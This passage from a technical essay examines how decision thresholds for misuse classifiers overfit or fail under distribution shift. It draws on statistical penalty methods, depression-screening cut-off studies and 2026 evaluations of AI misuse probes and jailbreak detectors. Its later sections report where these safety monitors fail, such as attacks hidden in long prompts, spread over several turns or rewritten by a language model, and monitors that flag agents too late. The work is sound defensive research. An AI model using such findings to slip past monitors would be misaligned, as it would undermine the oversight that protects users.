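In the second source, the penalised rules beat logistic regression mostly because they maximise utility, which the unpenalised cubic rule in the first row also does. The penalty's contribution is therefore the difference between the penalised rows and the first row. When missed harms and false alarms are weighted equally, the Rademacher penalty loses 0.3 points in the first source, and simulated maximal discrepancy gains 1.4 points in the second.

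Sun later repeated the study using programs Su had shared. The next table shows the percentage-point gain from simulated maximal discrepancy over the unpenalised cubic rule in both sets of results.

| Study and sample size | Source 1, equal costs | Source 1, nearly equal costs | Source 2, even stakes | Source 2, higher stakes in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su, 500 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +2.0 |
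| Su, 1,000 | +2.6 | +7.1 | +0.7 | +3.4 |
| Sun, 500 | −5.2 | +2.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Sun, 1,000 | −5.0 | +3.8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The second and fourth columns show a gain in every row, though two of those gains are only about half a point. In the first column, the two studies' results at 1,000 cases differ by more than seven points, which is larger than any gain in the table. In the third, one study shows a gain and the other does not. Neither study reports standard errors for these averages. The evidence that the penalty itself raises utility is therefore mixed, even in simulations built to suit the method.

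The VC penalty did worse than the unpenalised cubic rule in all four settings at 500 cases. In the second source, where only the cubic class contains the best rule, the cubic class was selected with the VC penalty in none of the 500 samples, because its penalty is too large. With two features, the VC dimension is 3 for linear rules and 10 for cubic ones. Even with the smallest *M* that the costs allow, the penalty for the cubic class is about 10.3 units higher than for the linear class on Su's scale. A cubic rule would have to beat the linear one by that much to be selected, but the best attainable expected utility in this setting, calculated from the true probabilities with even stakes, is only about 5.4.

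In the first source with equal costs, the VC penalty resulted in a linear rule in 88% of samples, and utility was 11 points lower than with the unpenalised cubic. Selecting a linear rule did little damage in the second source, because the linear rule gets 67.4% there.

### Overfitting or a poor search

Empirical utility changes in steps, so Su had to use simulated annealing, the random search mentioned earlier, and left its settings at the software's defaults. Such a search can stop at a poor rule, which is another reason to be careful with these numbers.

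Elliott and Lieli got 81.4% from an unpenalised cubic rule, while Su got 68.1%. Both figures appear to come from the same setting (the second source, even stakes, 500 cases), since the two papers' results for cubic logistic regression agree almost exactly. The 13-point difference is nearly ten times the gain from the penalty, and is probably due to Elliott and Lieli's better search.

One of Sun's results is also hard to explain by overfitting. When the maximum degree of the classes rose from three to five, simulated maximal discrepancy improved from 59.3% to 69.4% in the first source with equal costs. A cubic already has enough crossings there, so the extra degrees should mainly have added room to overfit. But they also gave the procedure two more searches to choose from, and a richer class may contain more good rules for a random search to find.

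Some of the apparent protection against overfitting could be protection against bad searches. An exact search would always give the cubic class the highest empirical utility, because it contains the other two classes. With a random search, the cubic class may score lower than one of the others, and a method that compares three searches can reject a search that went badly.

A developer tuning a single threshold can check every candidate, so the penalty can't improve results by compensating for a flawed search, and any overfitting that remains isn't caused by one.

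### Holding out data instead

Tenfold cross-validation, an alternative to a penalty, fits a rule on nine tenths of the sample, evaluates it on the rest, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for testing. Su found that it did worse than all four data-based penalties in every setting. It also did worse than always using the cubic rule.

Cross-validation scored lower than simulated maximal discrepancy because it was worse at picking the right class for a particular sample, not because it favoured the wrong classes overall. In the first source with equal costs, cross-validation chose the cubic in 46% of samples and simulated maximal discrepancy in 43%. If each method had picked classes at random, with the frequencies it actually produced, the average utility of each class implies that cross-validation would have scored 59.7% and simulated maximal discrepancy 58.8%. Their actual scores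 were 61.3% and 66.7%, so cross-validation beat random choice by only 1.6 percentage points, while the penalised method beat it by 7.9.

The random search may also have hurt cross-validation here. Cross-validation scores a class using ten rules, each fitted to part of the data, and then uses an eleventh rule fitted to all of it. If the search for the eleventh rule goes badly, the scores of the first ten don't reveal it. The penalised method's score includes the empirical utility of the rule that will be used, so a failed search lowers that score. Cross-validation might do much better with an exact search, but we can't tell from Su's study.

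Theoretical results are more favourable to hold-out methods. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2021), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, study a policymaker who must decide from sample data whom to treat. Their penalised welfare maximisation has the same structure as Su's method, but uses estimated welfare instead of empirical utility.

One of their penalties uses a hold-out sample. The policymaker fits a rule in each class on one half of the data, and the penalty is the rule's welfare on that half minus its welfare on the other half. Subtracting it gives

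welfare on first half − (welfare on first half − welfare on second half) = welfare on second half

Choosing the class whose rule does best on held-out data is a form of penalised selection, and Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove a guarantee for it of the same general kind as Su's. Computing the penalty doesn't require a VC dimension or random signs, but only half the data goes into fitting each rule.

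An older study more strongly favours holding out data. *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) compared a penalty derived from Vapnik's bounds, a penalty based on description length, and a hold-out test, with all errors counted equally. None of the three was best on every problem, and adjusting the constants in the penalties didn't change that.

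They also proved a limitation of penalties that depend only on a rule's error on the sample, the complexity of its class and the sample size. There are two types of problem on which the hold-out test does well, but every such penalty does badly on at least one of them. This result covers the VC penalty but not the Rademacher and discrepancy penalties, which measure how flexible a class is on the actual data, so it doesn't rule out the success of those two in Su's simulations.

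Kearns and his colleagues showed that the hold-out test can do much worse than another method if holding out examples makes the fitted rule much worse. That is a real danger with ten harmful examples, because holding out half of them leaves five for fitting. If the developer has only one class, consisting of all thresholds on one score, fitting produces a single threshold, so there are no candidates to compare on the held-out half. The held-out half still gives an unbiased estimate of that threshold's utility, which none of Su's penalties does.

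### Smoother objectives

Later work on unequal losses has largely replaced the step function itself. In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) note that maximising a step-shaped utility is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They substitute a convex loss, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In practice, the developer weights each example by the cost of misclassifying it, then runs ordinary logistic regression, boosting or a neural network.

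With costs of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, Babii and colleagues' formula gives weights of 200 and 2, the same as Su's. Weighted logistic regression then multiplies the odds of harm by 100, so a request with a true probability of 1/101 comes out at exactly one half, and the developer flags everything above that. Babii and colleagues prove that, if the model is flexible enough, the best rule under the smooth loss makes the same decisions as the best rule under the true costs. They assume that losses are bounded and that no case has a probability too close to 0 or 1. The second assumption fits bail decisions, their application, better than it fits AI traffic, where most requests are almost certainly harmless.

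Sun builds on the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the most space on either side. An example adds to the loss if it is on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but too close. The loss grows with how far the example falls short of the required distance, and is multiplied by the cost of the error. Sun also lets the developer divide the space with a number ρ between 0 and 1. At 1/2 the boundary lies in the middle, and a lower value moves it towards the negative cases, which suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid misses.

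The best version overall used polynomials of degree five, with ρ at 1/2. With 500 cases, it scored 81.2% and 83.2% in the first source, and 78.4% and 69.3% in the second. The corresponding figures for simulated maximal discrepancy, with polynomials up to the same degree, were 69.4%, 67.2%, 69.0% and 52.9%. A version with a kernel, which lets the boundary take almost any smooth shape, scored between the two in every setting. The margin alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the same method restricted to cubics scored only 64.9% in the second source with even stakes.

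The method's complexity penalty depends on the size of the rule's coefficients. Unlike Su's penalty, it differs between rules in the same class, so it can change which of them the method selects.

Including the costs in the objective seems to matter far more than fine adjustments for overfitting. An ordinary support vector machine with cubic rules, which ignores costs, scored −6.5% in the second source with even stakes, slightly worse than deciding every case by coin flip. Adding the two costs to the same method raised its score to 64.9%, a much larger effect than any of those above, even though a false alarm was only three times as costly as a miss.

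A smooth objective can also move a single threshold, which Su's penalty can't. In the ten-request example, with harmful scores as low as 0.40 in the source but none below 0.55 in the sample, the methods give these results (ignoring the coefficient penalty in Sun's method):

| Objective | Threshold | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Step-shaped utility, with or without Su's penalty | 0.52 | −10.2 |
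| Margin-based, ρ = 1/2 | 0.46 | −5.2 |
| Margin-based, ρ = 1/4 | 0.415 | −1.5 |
| Cost-weighted logistic regression | 0.39 | −0.26 |

The step-shaped utility is the same whether a harmful request scores just above the threshold or far above it. The other objectives penalise scores just above the threshold, using the weight given to a miss, and so set the threshold some distance below the lowest harmful score. Here that gap happens to cover the harmful requests missing from the sample. Ten requests are too few to show how often this works, and the best result is partly due to luck.

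Logistic regression can set the threshold badly in at least two ways. Under the logistic loss, a harmful request adds more to the loss the lower it scores, so a single well-disguised attack with a weight of 200 could pull the threshold far down and cause many false alarms for users. And if the sample separates perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression puts the threshold midway between the two groups, however the two kinds of error are weighted. If harmless scores went up to 0.40 and harmful ones started at 0.70, the threshold would be 0.55. Sun's ρ gives the developer some control in this case, and a value of 1/4 would put the threshold at 0.475.

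Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, still use the step function to fit medical scoring systems with whole-number points. Their objective, net benefit, counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by the odds at the cutoff. At a cutoff of 1/101, each false positive subtracts a hundredth of what a true positive adds. They average net benefit over several cutoffs, so they don't have to choose a single weighting of the two errors, and subtract a fixed penalty for each feature the system uses.

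In an example with 312 lung cancer patients, the penalty for each feature was 0.001. Catching one more patient at every cutoff adds about 0.003, so even a very small improvement is enough to justify including a feature. The penalty serves more to keep the score short and readable than to prevent overfitting. Chi and Birbil use integer programming, which can find the exact optimum, and switch to simulated annealing only when the data set is too large.

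### Cheap misses and common positives

None of Su's settings looks much like misuse detection. In the first source, a miss never counts more than 1.3 times as much as a false alarm. In the second, false alarms count three times as much as misses, which is the opposite of the imbalance in misuse detection. Counting a miss 100 times as much as a false alarm is far outside this range, and a method that does well at 3 to 1 could behave quite differently when one example counts as much as a hundred others.

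Positive cases are also plentiful. They make up about half of the first source, and in the second, every case is more likely to be positive than negative. A developer who sampled 500 requests at random from traffic that is 1% harmful would have about five harmful examples, while Su's methods had 250 or more.

The simulated task also differs from that of a developer who has a fixed score and a single threshold to set. For that developer, all five penalised rows in the first table would be identical to an unpenalised row.

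A simple calculation suggests that having few harmful examples can sharply raise the miss rate. When misses are very costly, tuning tends to put the threshold just below the lowest harmful score in the sample. With *m* harmful examples, that threshold misses 1/(*m* + 1) of later harmful requests on average, if they come from the same source as the sample. The miss rate is then 0.4% with 250 harmful examples and 17% with five.

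## Resampled patient data: cut-offs tuned on small samples

Medical researchers have measured how much a tuned threshold overfits. A screening questionnaire gives each patient a score, and a researcher picks the cut-off for a positive result, often from a sample with few ill people. Setting a single threshold on a guard model's score is the same problem, with harmful requests in place of ill patients. Medical researchers also have pooled records of tens of thousands of people who took both a questionnaire and a diagnostic interview. They can draw small samples from these records, tune a cut-off on each, and compare the result with the full data.

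Medical papers report sensitivity, the share of ill people a test catches, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity, so a sample that overstates sensitivity by six percentage points understates the miss rate by six.

### Ten cases in a hundred people

The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) studied how tuning affects its cut-off. They cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires. The studies had a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of them, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended using the new cut-off.

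Levis and her colleagues treated data from 100 studies of the PHQ-9, with 44,503 participants, as a complete population. Of these participants, 4,541 (10%) had major depression. A cut-off of 8 had the highest Youden index, meaning the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It correctly flagged 80.4% of participants with major depression and correctly cleared 82.0% of those without it.

The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples, with replacement, at each of four sizes. In each sample they chose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, breaking ties at random. They compared its sensitivity and specificity in the sample with the population values for a cut-off of 8. Their manuscript of the same study, *Variability and bias in optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2024), gives some of the details for the two middle sizes.

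| People in sample | Cases, on average | Range of chosen cut-offs | Samples that missed the best cut-off | Sensitivity overstated by (points) | Specificity overstated by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 to 21 | 83% | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 3 to 14 | 78% | 4.9 | −0.3 |
| 500 | 51 | 4 to 13 | 74% | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 5 to 11 | 67% | 1.8 | −0.6 |

Even with 1,000 people per sample, two samples in three did not give the best cut-off, although 79% gave 7, 8 or 9. With ten cases, the theoretical margin on the miss rate is 43 points, nearly seven times the average bias of 6.4, but that margin has to cover unlucky samples as well as typical ones.

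In the 100 original studies, the best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. The resampled studies had a spread nearly as wide, even though they all came from one population. Chance alone can therefore produce differences that researchers often attribute to the kind of patient in each study. Chance could also explain why a developer with 20 harmful examples in each of two languages finds a different best threshold for each.

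### How tuning inflates the figures

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) explain the mechanism in *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*. An ROC curve plots the share of ill people caught against the share of healthy people wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The curve is smooth in a large sample but jagged in a small one, where lowering the cut-off can catch another case without adding a false alarm. The cut-off with the highest Youden index usually lies where the jagged curve happens to rise above the true one.

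They measured the effect in simulations, with 2,000 samples for each setting. In the basic setting, healthy people scored 100 on average and ill people 120, both with a standard deviation of 10. The best cut-off was 110, where sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. In samples of 20 ill and 20 healthy people, the median estimate of both figures was 90%. In samples of 200 people, it was 86%. Overestimates of more than five percentage points occurred in 60% of the smaller samples and 27% of the larger ones.

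The bias also seems to appear in published research. Leeflang and her co-authors found five systematic reviews that included both studies that tuned their cut-offs and studies that fixed them in advance. Tests looked better in the tuned studies, by about the equivalent of a rise from 84% to 87.4% on both measures. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero.

Tuning distorts sensitivity more than specificity in the PHQ-9 samples because only one person in ten was depressed. In a sample of 100, sensitivity at a cut-off of 8 is estimated from about 10 depressed people, with a standard error of 12.6 points, and specificity from about 90 people without depression, with a standard error of 4.0. Tuning favours cut-offs where chance has raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and chance moves sensitivity much more.

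The distribution of scores may also contribute, since Levis and colleagues point out that cases had scores spread widely around 13, while most other people scored close to zero. But Leeflang's simulations suggest that the number of people in each group matters a great deal by itself. With the total sample size held constant, the median bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity when 10% of people were ill, and 2.2 and 6.7 when 90% were ill. Harmful examples are the scarce ones for a misuse classifier, so its measured miss rate is less trustworthy than its false-alarm rate.

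The average bias in specificity was small, but estimates from individual samples differed more in both directions. Specificity estimates were 16 to 17 points below the population value at a cut-off of 8 in samples where a cut-off of 5 or lower was selected, and 9 to 11 points above it where the selected cut-off was 11 or higher. Much of this reflects a real difference between cut-offs, since a cut-off of 5 flags more healthy people than a cut-off of 8.

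When Levis and her colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 8 in every sample, the bias nearly disappeared. Average sensitivity was within 0.8 points of the population value at every sample size, and average specificity was within 0.1. The estimate from a single sample of 100 could still be far off, because the sample contained only about ten cases. The traditional cut-off of 10, also fixed in advance, would have given unbiased estimates too, although its Youden index is lower in this population.

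### A large reporting error and a small loss

The PHQ-9 figures compare the reported performance of the chosen cut-off with the true performance of the best one, so they don't measure overfitting directly. The two are related:

overfitting = (reported value − best available value) + (best available value − true value of the chosen cut-off)

The second bracket is the loss from choosing a worse cut-off, and it can't be negative. In samples of 100, the reported Youden index exceeded the best available one by 7.0 points on average (6.4 for sensitivity plus 0.6 for specificity), so average overfitting was at least 7.0 points.

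Some of the error in reported performance clearly doesn't come from choosing a bad cut-off. Even samples that yielded a cut-off of exactly 8, which was a sound choice, overstated sensitivity on average.

A study of another questionnaire supports the same conclusion. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) resampled data from 13,255 people who took the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The best cut-off was 11. With 1,000 people, 71% of samples found it, more than twice the share for the PHQ-9, but samples of this size still overstated sensitivity by 1.4 points, against 1.8 for the PHQ-9. With 100 people, 30% of samples found the best cut-off, against 17% for the PHQ-9, and sensitivity was overstated by 6.5 points, against 6.4. Finding the right cut-off more often did little to make the reported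 sensitivity more accurate.

The loss can be small because performance changes slowly near its peak. In Leeflang's basic setting, choosing a cut-off of 113 instead of 110 lowers sensitivity from 84.1% to 75.8% but raises specificity to 90.3%, so the Youden index drops by only about 2 points. At 115 it drops by about 6. A typical sample of 40 people overstates the index by about 12 points. The loss at 113 is small only if sensitivity and specificity deserve equal weight, because that cut-off misses about 50% more cases than 110 does.

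Bootstrapping can measure overfitting directly. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) did this in their paper on *cutpointr*, software for choosing cut-offs, using suicidality questionnaire data from 532 people, 36 of whom had previously attempted suicide. They redrew the data 1,000 times with replacement, tuned the cut-off on each redrawn sample, and tested it on the people left out. Sensitivity averaged 90.0% on the people used for tuning and 86.8% on those left out. Specificity, which is measured on the much larger group without a previous attempt, fell only from 85.7% to 85.4%. The cut-off was fairly stable, coming out the same in 777 of the 1,000 samples.

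Elsewhere the cut-off can be very unstable, even when the quality of the score is well established. *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease* reports a bootstrap check of a blood marker for liver cancer. The area under the curve, which measures how well the marker ranks patients without a cut-off, was 0.754, with estimated optimism of less than 0.001. The tuned cut-off had a median of 142 units, with a 95% range from 59 to 716. Developers often report the area under the curve for guard models, but a precise value doesn't mean they have enough data to set the threshold.

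### Smoothing and averaging

Su's penalty would have left all of these choices unchanged. Medical statisticians have instead tried to make the search less sensitive to individual patients.

Leeflang and her co-authors tested several remedies on samples of 40 patients, half of them ill, where ordinary tuning typically overstated each measure by about 5 points. One remedy fits a smooth curve through the sample's jagged curve and uses the best point on the smooth one. Its bias, ignoring direction, averaged 2.3 points across five settings. Another assumes that scores follow a known type of distribution and calculates the cut-off from the fitted distributions. Its average bias was 2.0 points with a gamma distribution, which can take many shapes, and 5.9 with a normal distribution, because some of the simulated scores were skewed. Assuming a normal distribution could give a median error as low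 as one point when scores were normal, but it understated sensitivity by 2 to 13 points when they were skewed.

They also tried leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one person at a time, and the bias averaged 2.9 points. This method corrects only the reported performance, not the cut-off. Smoothing and fitted distributions can change the cut-off as well.

Thiele and Hirschfeld measured how far the chosen cut-off was from the best one. They compared seven methods of choosing it, simulating 10,000 samples in each of 108 settings. Each sample had between 30 and 1,000 people, half of them positive. When scores were normally distributed, ordinary tuning on 1,000 people had about the same median error as the normal-distribution method on 30. But the normal-distribution method gave the wrong cut-off when scores were skewed.

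For skewed scores, two other methods did best. The first redraws the sample many times, tunes a cut-off on each redrawn sample, and averages the cut-offs. It worked best when samples were small and the two groups overlapped heavily. The second fits a smooth curve to performance at each possible cut-off and picks the cut-off where the curve peaks. It was better with larger samples and clearer separation between the groups. Both methods work with any error costs, while the software's normal-distribution method and its method of smoothing the two score distributions work only for the Youden index.

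On the suicidality data, smoothing the score distributions raised the average sum of sensitivity and specificity among men from 1.48 to 1.54, measured on people left out of the tuning. Smoothing therefore improved actual performance by about six percentage points, as well as making the reported performance more accurate, but this result comes from one small data set.

These remedies may work less well when misses are very costly, because a redrawn sample can't contain a harmful request that scores lower than all those in the original. In the ten-request example, averaging over redrawn samples lowers the threshold from 0.52 to about 0.46, which roughly halves the expected cost. But the drop is this large only because the example breaks ties by choosing the lowest of the equally good thresholds. If it used the midpoint between neighbouring scores, as Thiele and Hirschfeld's software can, averaging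 would lower the threshold only from 0.535 to about 0.53.

### How far the comparison goes

Most of this evidence comes from cut-offs that give equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) compares four criteria, including the Youden index, and all of them treat sensitivity and specificity symmetrically. Thiele and Hirschfeld give an example in which a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and they remark that it leads to similar cut-offs. We should expect this because their data contain about 14 negative cases for every positive one, so the Youden index already counts a miss as heavily as about 14 false alarms.

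Weighting the two error rates unequally can greatly increase the loss from a wrong cut-off. If the miss rate in Leeflang's basic setting is weighted ten times as heavily as the false-alarm rate, the best cut-off falls from 110 to 98.5, where the test misses 1.6% of cases and wrongly flags 56% of healthy people. Setting the cut-off five units too high triples the miss rate to 4.9% and adds 14 points to the weighted sum of the two rates, while setting it five units too low adds only 6.5. With equal weights, a five-unit error in either direction adds about 6 points. The small losses in the medical examples may therefore not carry over to a classifier tuned mainly to avoid misses.

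The PHQ-9 also has only 28 possible scores, while a misuse classifier's score can take almost any value, so there are more thresholds to choose from. Levis and her colleagues drew their samples from the same population they used to judge the cut-offs, so the bias they measured is due to chance alone. A misuse classifier's performance could fall by considerably more between tuning and use, because some users, unlike the patients, rewrite what they submit to stay below the threshold.

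## Experiments on misuse classifiers: thresholds moved to new data

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe on one set of data, tuned its threshold on a second, and measured its errors on nine kinds of test data, most of them quite unlike the tuning data. Together with other studies from 2026, their results let us compare the damage from tuning on a small sample with the damage from tuning on the wrong kind of data.

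### What the weights imply

The threshold minimises a weighted average of error rates, with no complexity penalty. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

The weight on an error rate combines the cost of the error with how common the class is, so the implied costs depend on prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%,

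miss cost ÷ false-alarm cost = (5 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (50 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 100

Under these weights, a miss therefore counts as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The same weights would imply a ratio of 10 if one request in 100 were an attack, and 1,000 if one in 10,000 were.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, which at a prevalence of 0.1% implies that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. They raised the weight to 5, implying a ratio of 100, after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the probe they chose for further experiments, the change cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false alarms on ordinary short requests from 0.2% to 0.7%. At the same prevalence, that is about 60 extra false alarms for each extra catch, which is worthwhile at a ratio of 100 but not at 20. The new weight seems sensible, but they revised the objective after looking at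 results, and a penalty calculated for a single threshold doesn't account for that kind of choice.

### Two conditions out of nine

The tuning data covered only two of the nine test conditions, ordinary short requests and short attacks. It contained no harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold. An appendix lists validation examples for several other conditions, but the main description of the data marks only these two as used for validation.

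The table gives percentage error rates for three of the probes. The selected probe averages scores within short windows of text and takes the highest average. The plain attention probe averages scores over the whole prompt, giving some words more weight than others. The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring words anywhere in the prompt.

| Error and test condition | In tuning data? | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | MultiMax probe, 20 heads |
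|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | No | 1.2 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| False alarms, short security questions | No | 6.7 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| False alarms, security conversations | No | 11.5 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Misses, short attacks | Yes | 8.6 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Misses, attacks in long prompts | No | 3.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | No | 26.3 | 35.9 | 20.9 |
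| Misses, known jailbreaks | No | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Misses, attacks rewritten by a language model | No | 42.5 | 43.4 | 38.5 |

On the two conditions in the tuning data, the three probes are within 1.5 percentage points of each other. On long prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one probe flags 82% of harmless prompts and another misses 88% of attacks. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident, which would explain the false alarms. Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes a short attack, which would explain the misses.

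These errors are too large to be explained by the size of the tuning sample. Kramár and colleagues tuned on 8,283 ordinary requests and 483 attacks. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, the sample's false-alarm rate is within 1.5 percentage points of the true rate at every threshold, and its miss rate is within 6.2, each with 95% confidence. Those margins apply only to new requests of the same kind as those in the sample.

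Some differences between rows come from how hard each kind of attack is to detect rather than from a badly placed threshold. For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly whether each request was an attack, which involves no threshold. It missed 6.1% of attacks in long prompts, 13.5% of attacks over several turns and 20.7% of rewritten attacks.

Overfitting and distribution shift can't be separated exactly in this study, because it has no test sample from the same source as the tuning data. Even the ordinary short requests differ, since those in the test set are all coding requests, which the tuning set left out. This difference was deliberate and makes the test more realistic.

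Training an attention probe on long prompts fixed the worst failure. The probe then missed only 1.3% of long attacks and falsely flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

### A hundred training runs

Training a probe starts from random numbers set by a seed, so different seeds give different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the version with the lowest error on the tuning data. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average across ten types, with a median of 0.3, though it slightly raised the error for one type. The type of probe mattered much more, since the best type had a typical error of 2.5% and a simple linear probe had 6.4%.

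Picking the best seed on the test data would have lowered the error by about 2.1 points on average. Some of that reduction is luck on the test data, but results on the tuning data were clearly only a weak predictor of which probe would do well in the other seven conditions.

A complexity penalty wouldn't have improved the choice, because it would have risen by the same amount for every seed. With 100 seeds, there are up to 100 times as many ways to label the tuning sample, which raises Su's VC penalty by about 23%.

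Ordinary overfitting is easier to see in another part of the study, where the researchers used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 probe designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The winning designs improved less on test data than on validation data. The researchers attribute a large early improvement to noise, because some seeds happened to suit the metric, and they reduced the problem by scoring each design over several seeds. Searching through thousands of designs is much closer to the problem SRM was made for than tuning one threshold is.

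### Sweeping thresholds on test data

Kramár and colleagues also tested cascades, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. They plotted cost against error by sweeping over thresholds on the test data. They argue that this isn't a problem because they swept only one parameter.

I think this is mostly right for large differences and doubtful for small ones. A cascade has two thresholds: the probe lets a request through below one and flags it above the other. That still allows far fewer distinct rules than a search over probe designs. But the test set has few of the prompts that count most toward the overall error. The published overall errors match a calculation that averages the rates within each of three groups (ordinary traffic, harmless security questions and attacks) before applying the weights. In that calculation, the 812 ordinary long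 prompts account for 44% of the total weight. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, chance typically moves the rate on those prompts by about 0.4 points and the overall error by 0.17 points. The overall errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.04% and 2.21%, also differ by 0.17 points. Kramár and colleagues warn that most points on their plot have overlapping error bars.

A single threshold can also hurt performance more than this. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that watch an AI agent work through a task. A monitor succeeds only if its first flag comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completes the harmful goal. On tasks whose harm builds up over several steps, the best monitor in the main comparison succeeded about half the time when the researchers chose the threshold on the evaluation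 data. Setting thresholds on separate calibration data lowered success rates by about 12 percentage points on average.

Part of that drop may come from having only about 58 harmless transcripts for calibration, rather than from an overly favourable evaluation. The measure of success also makes overfitting easier. Raising the threshold can never lower a miss rate, but here it can turn an early flag into a timely one or a timely flag into a late one. Success can therefore rise and fall many times as the threshold increases, which gives a search more chance peaks to select.

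### Splitting a rise in false alarms

To tell sampling error from distribution shift, a developer needs a fresh labelled sample from the tuning source as well as a sample from the new source. The rise in false alarms then splits into two parts:

new-source rate − tuning rate = (fresh-sample rate − tuning rate) + (new-source rate − fresh-sample rate)

The first bracket contains overfitting and ordinary sampling error. The second contains distribution shift, plus the sampling error of the two test samples.

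Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, report all three rates. They asked seven models that read both images and text to classify inputs as safe or unsafe. One of their scores averages a model's answers to 15 wordings of the question. On the training part of UnsafeBench, an image benchmark with 8,109 training examples, they set each threshold to catch as many unsafe inputs as possible with false alarms on at most 5% of safe ones. Averaged over the seven models, the false-alarm rate was 6.0% on UnsafeBench's own test examples and 17.4% on another benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench. If the training rate was at its 5% limit,

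17.4 − 5.0 = (6.0 − 5.0) + (17.4 − 6.0) = 1.0 + 11.4

So about 8% of the rise comes from sampling error and overfitting, and 92% from the change of benchmark. Even the 1.0 points may be mostly chance, because the UnsafeBench test set has only about 1,260 safe images, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way on one model's false-alarm rate.

The catch rate also rose, from 29.7% to 40.7%, so someone who monitored only misses would have thought the classifier had improved. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 100, the extra catches would save 11 units per 1,000 requests, but the extra false alarms would cost 114.

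A complexity penalty applies only to the first bracket. For a threshold tuned on 8,109 examples with equal error costs, Su's VC penalty is equivalent to 4.7 percentage points of error. With 100 times as many examples, the penalty would fall to 0.6 points and the first bracket would shrink towards zero. The 11.4 points would remain, because the formula does not depend on the new source. The guarantees from order statistics and conformal risk control have the same limitation.

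A result from Weng and colleagues hints that simpler rules might still transfer better for other reasons. They compared the averaged score with a single wording chosen from the 15, after correcting the probabilities of both on UnsafeBench. The single wording had more accurate probabilities on UnsafeBench for all seven models, but the average was more accurate on HoliSafe-Bench for six of them. One explanation is that the single wording, which came from a much larger search, overfitted to its benchmark. Another is that averaging 15 answers cancels out the quirks of individual wordings. Both corrected scores had false alarm rates well above 5% on HoliSafe-Bench, at 19.5% for the single wording and 17.4% for the average.

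### Curated prompts and real users

Moving a threshold from curated prompts to real users' prompts can have a similar effect. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals and one that measures how improbable the text is. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to two collections of real users' prompts. On ToxicChat, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5% of prompts.

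The design includes two good checks on sampling error. With 200 prompts, chance could push the false-alarm rate up to about 9%, and most of the rates on real prompts are above that, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples the same size as the Dolly sample. These thresholds raised fewer false alarms on ToxicChat, so sample size wasn't the cause.

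The result of a check like this can depend on the choice of bound. With 200 prompts, the inequality that Chen and colleagues use to set thresholds would allow a rate of up to 14.6%, so a developer who relied on it would have attributed MTK's lowest rate, 11.6%, to chance.

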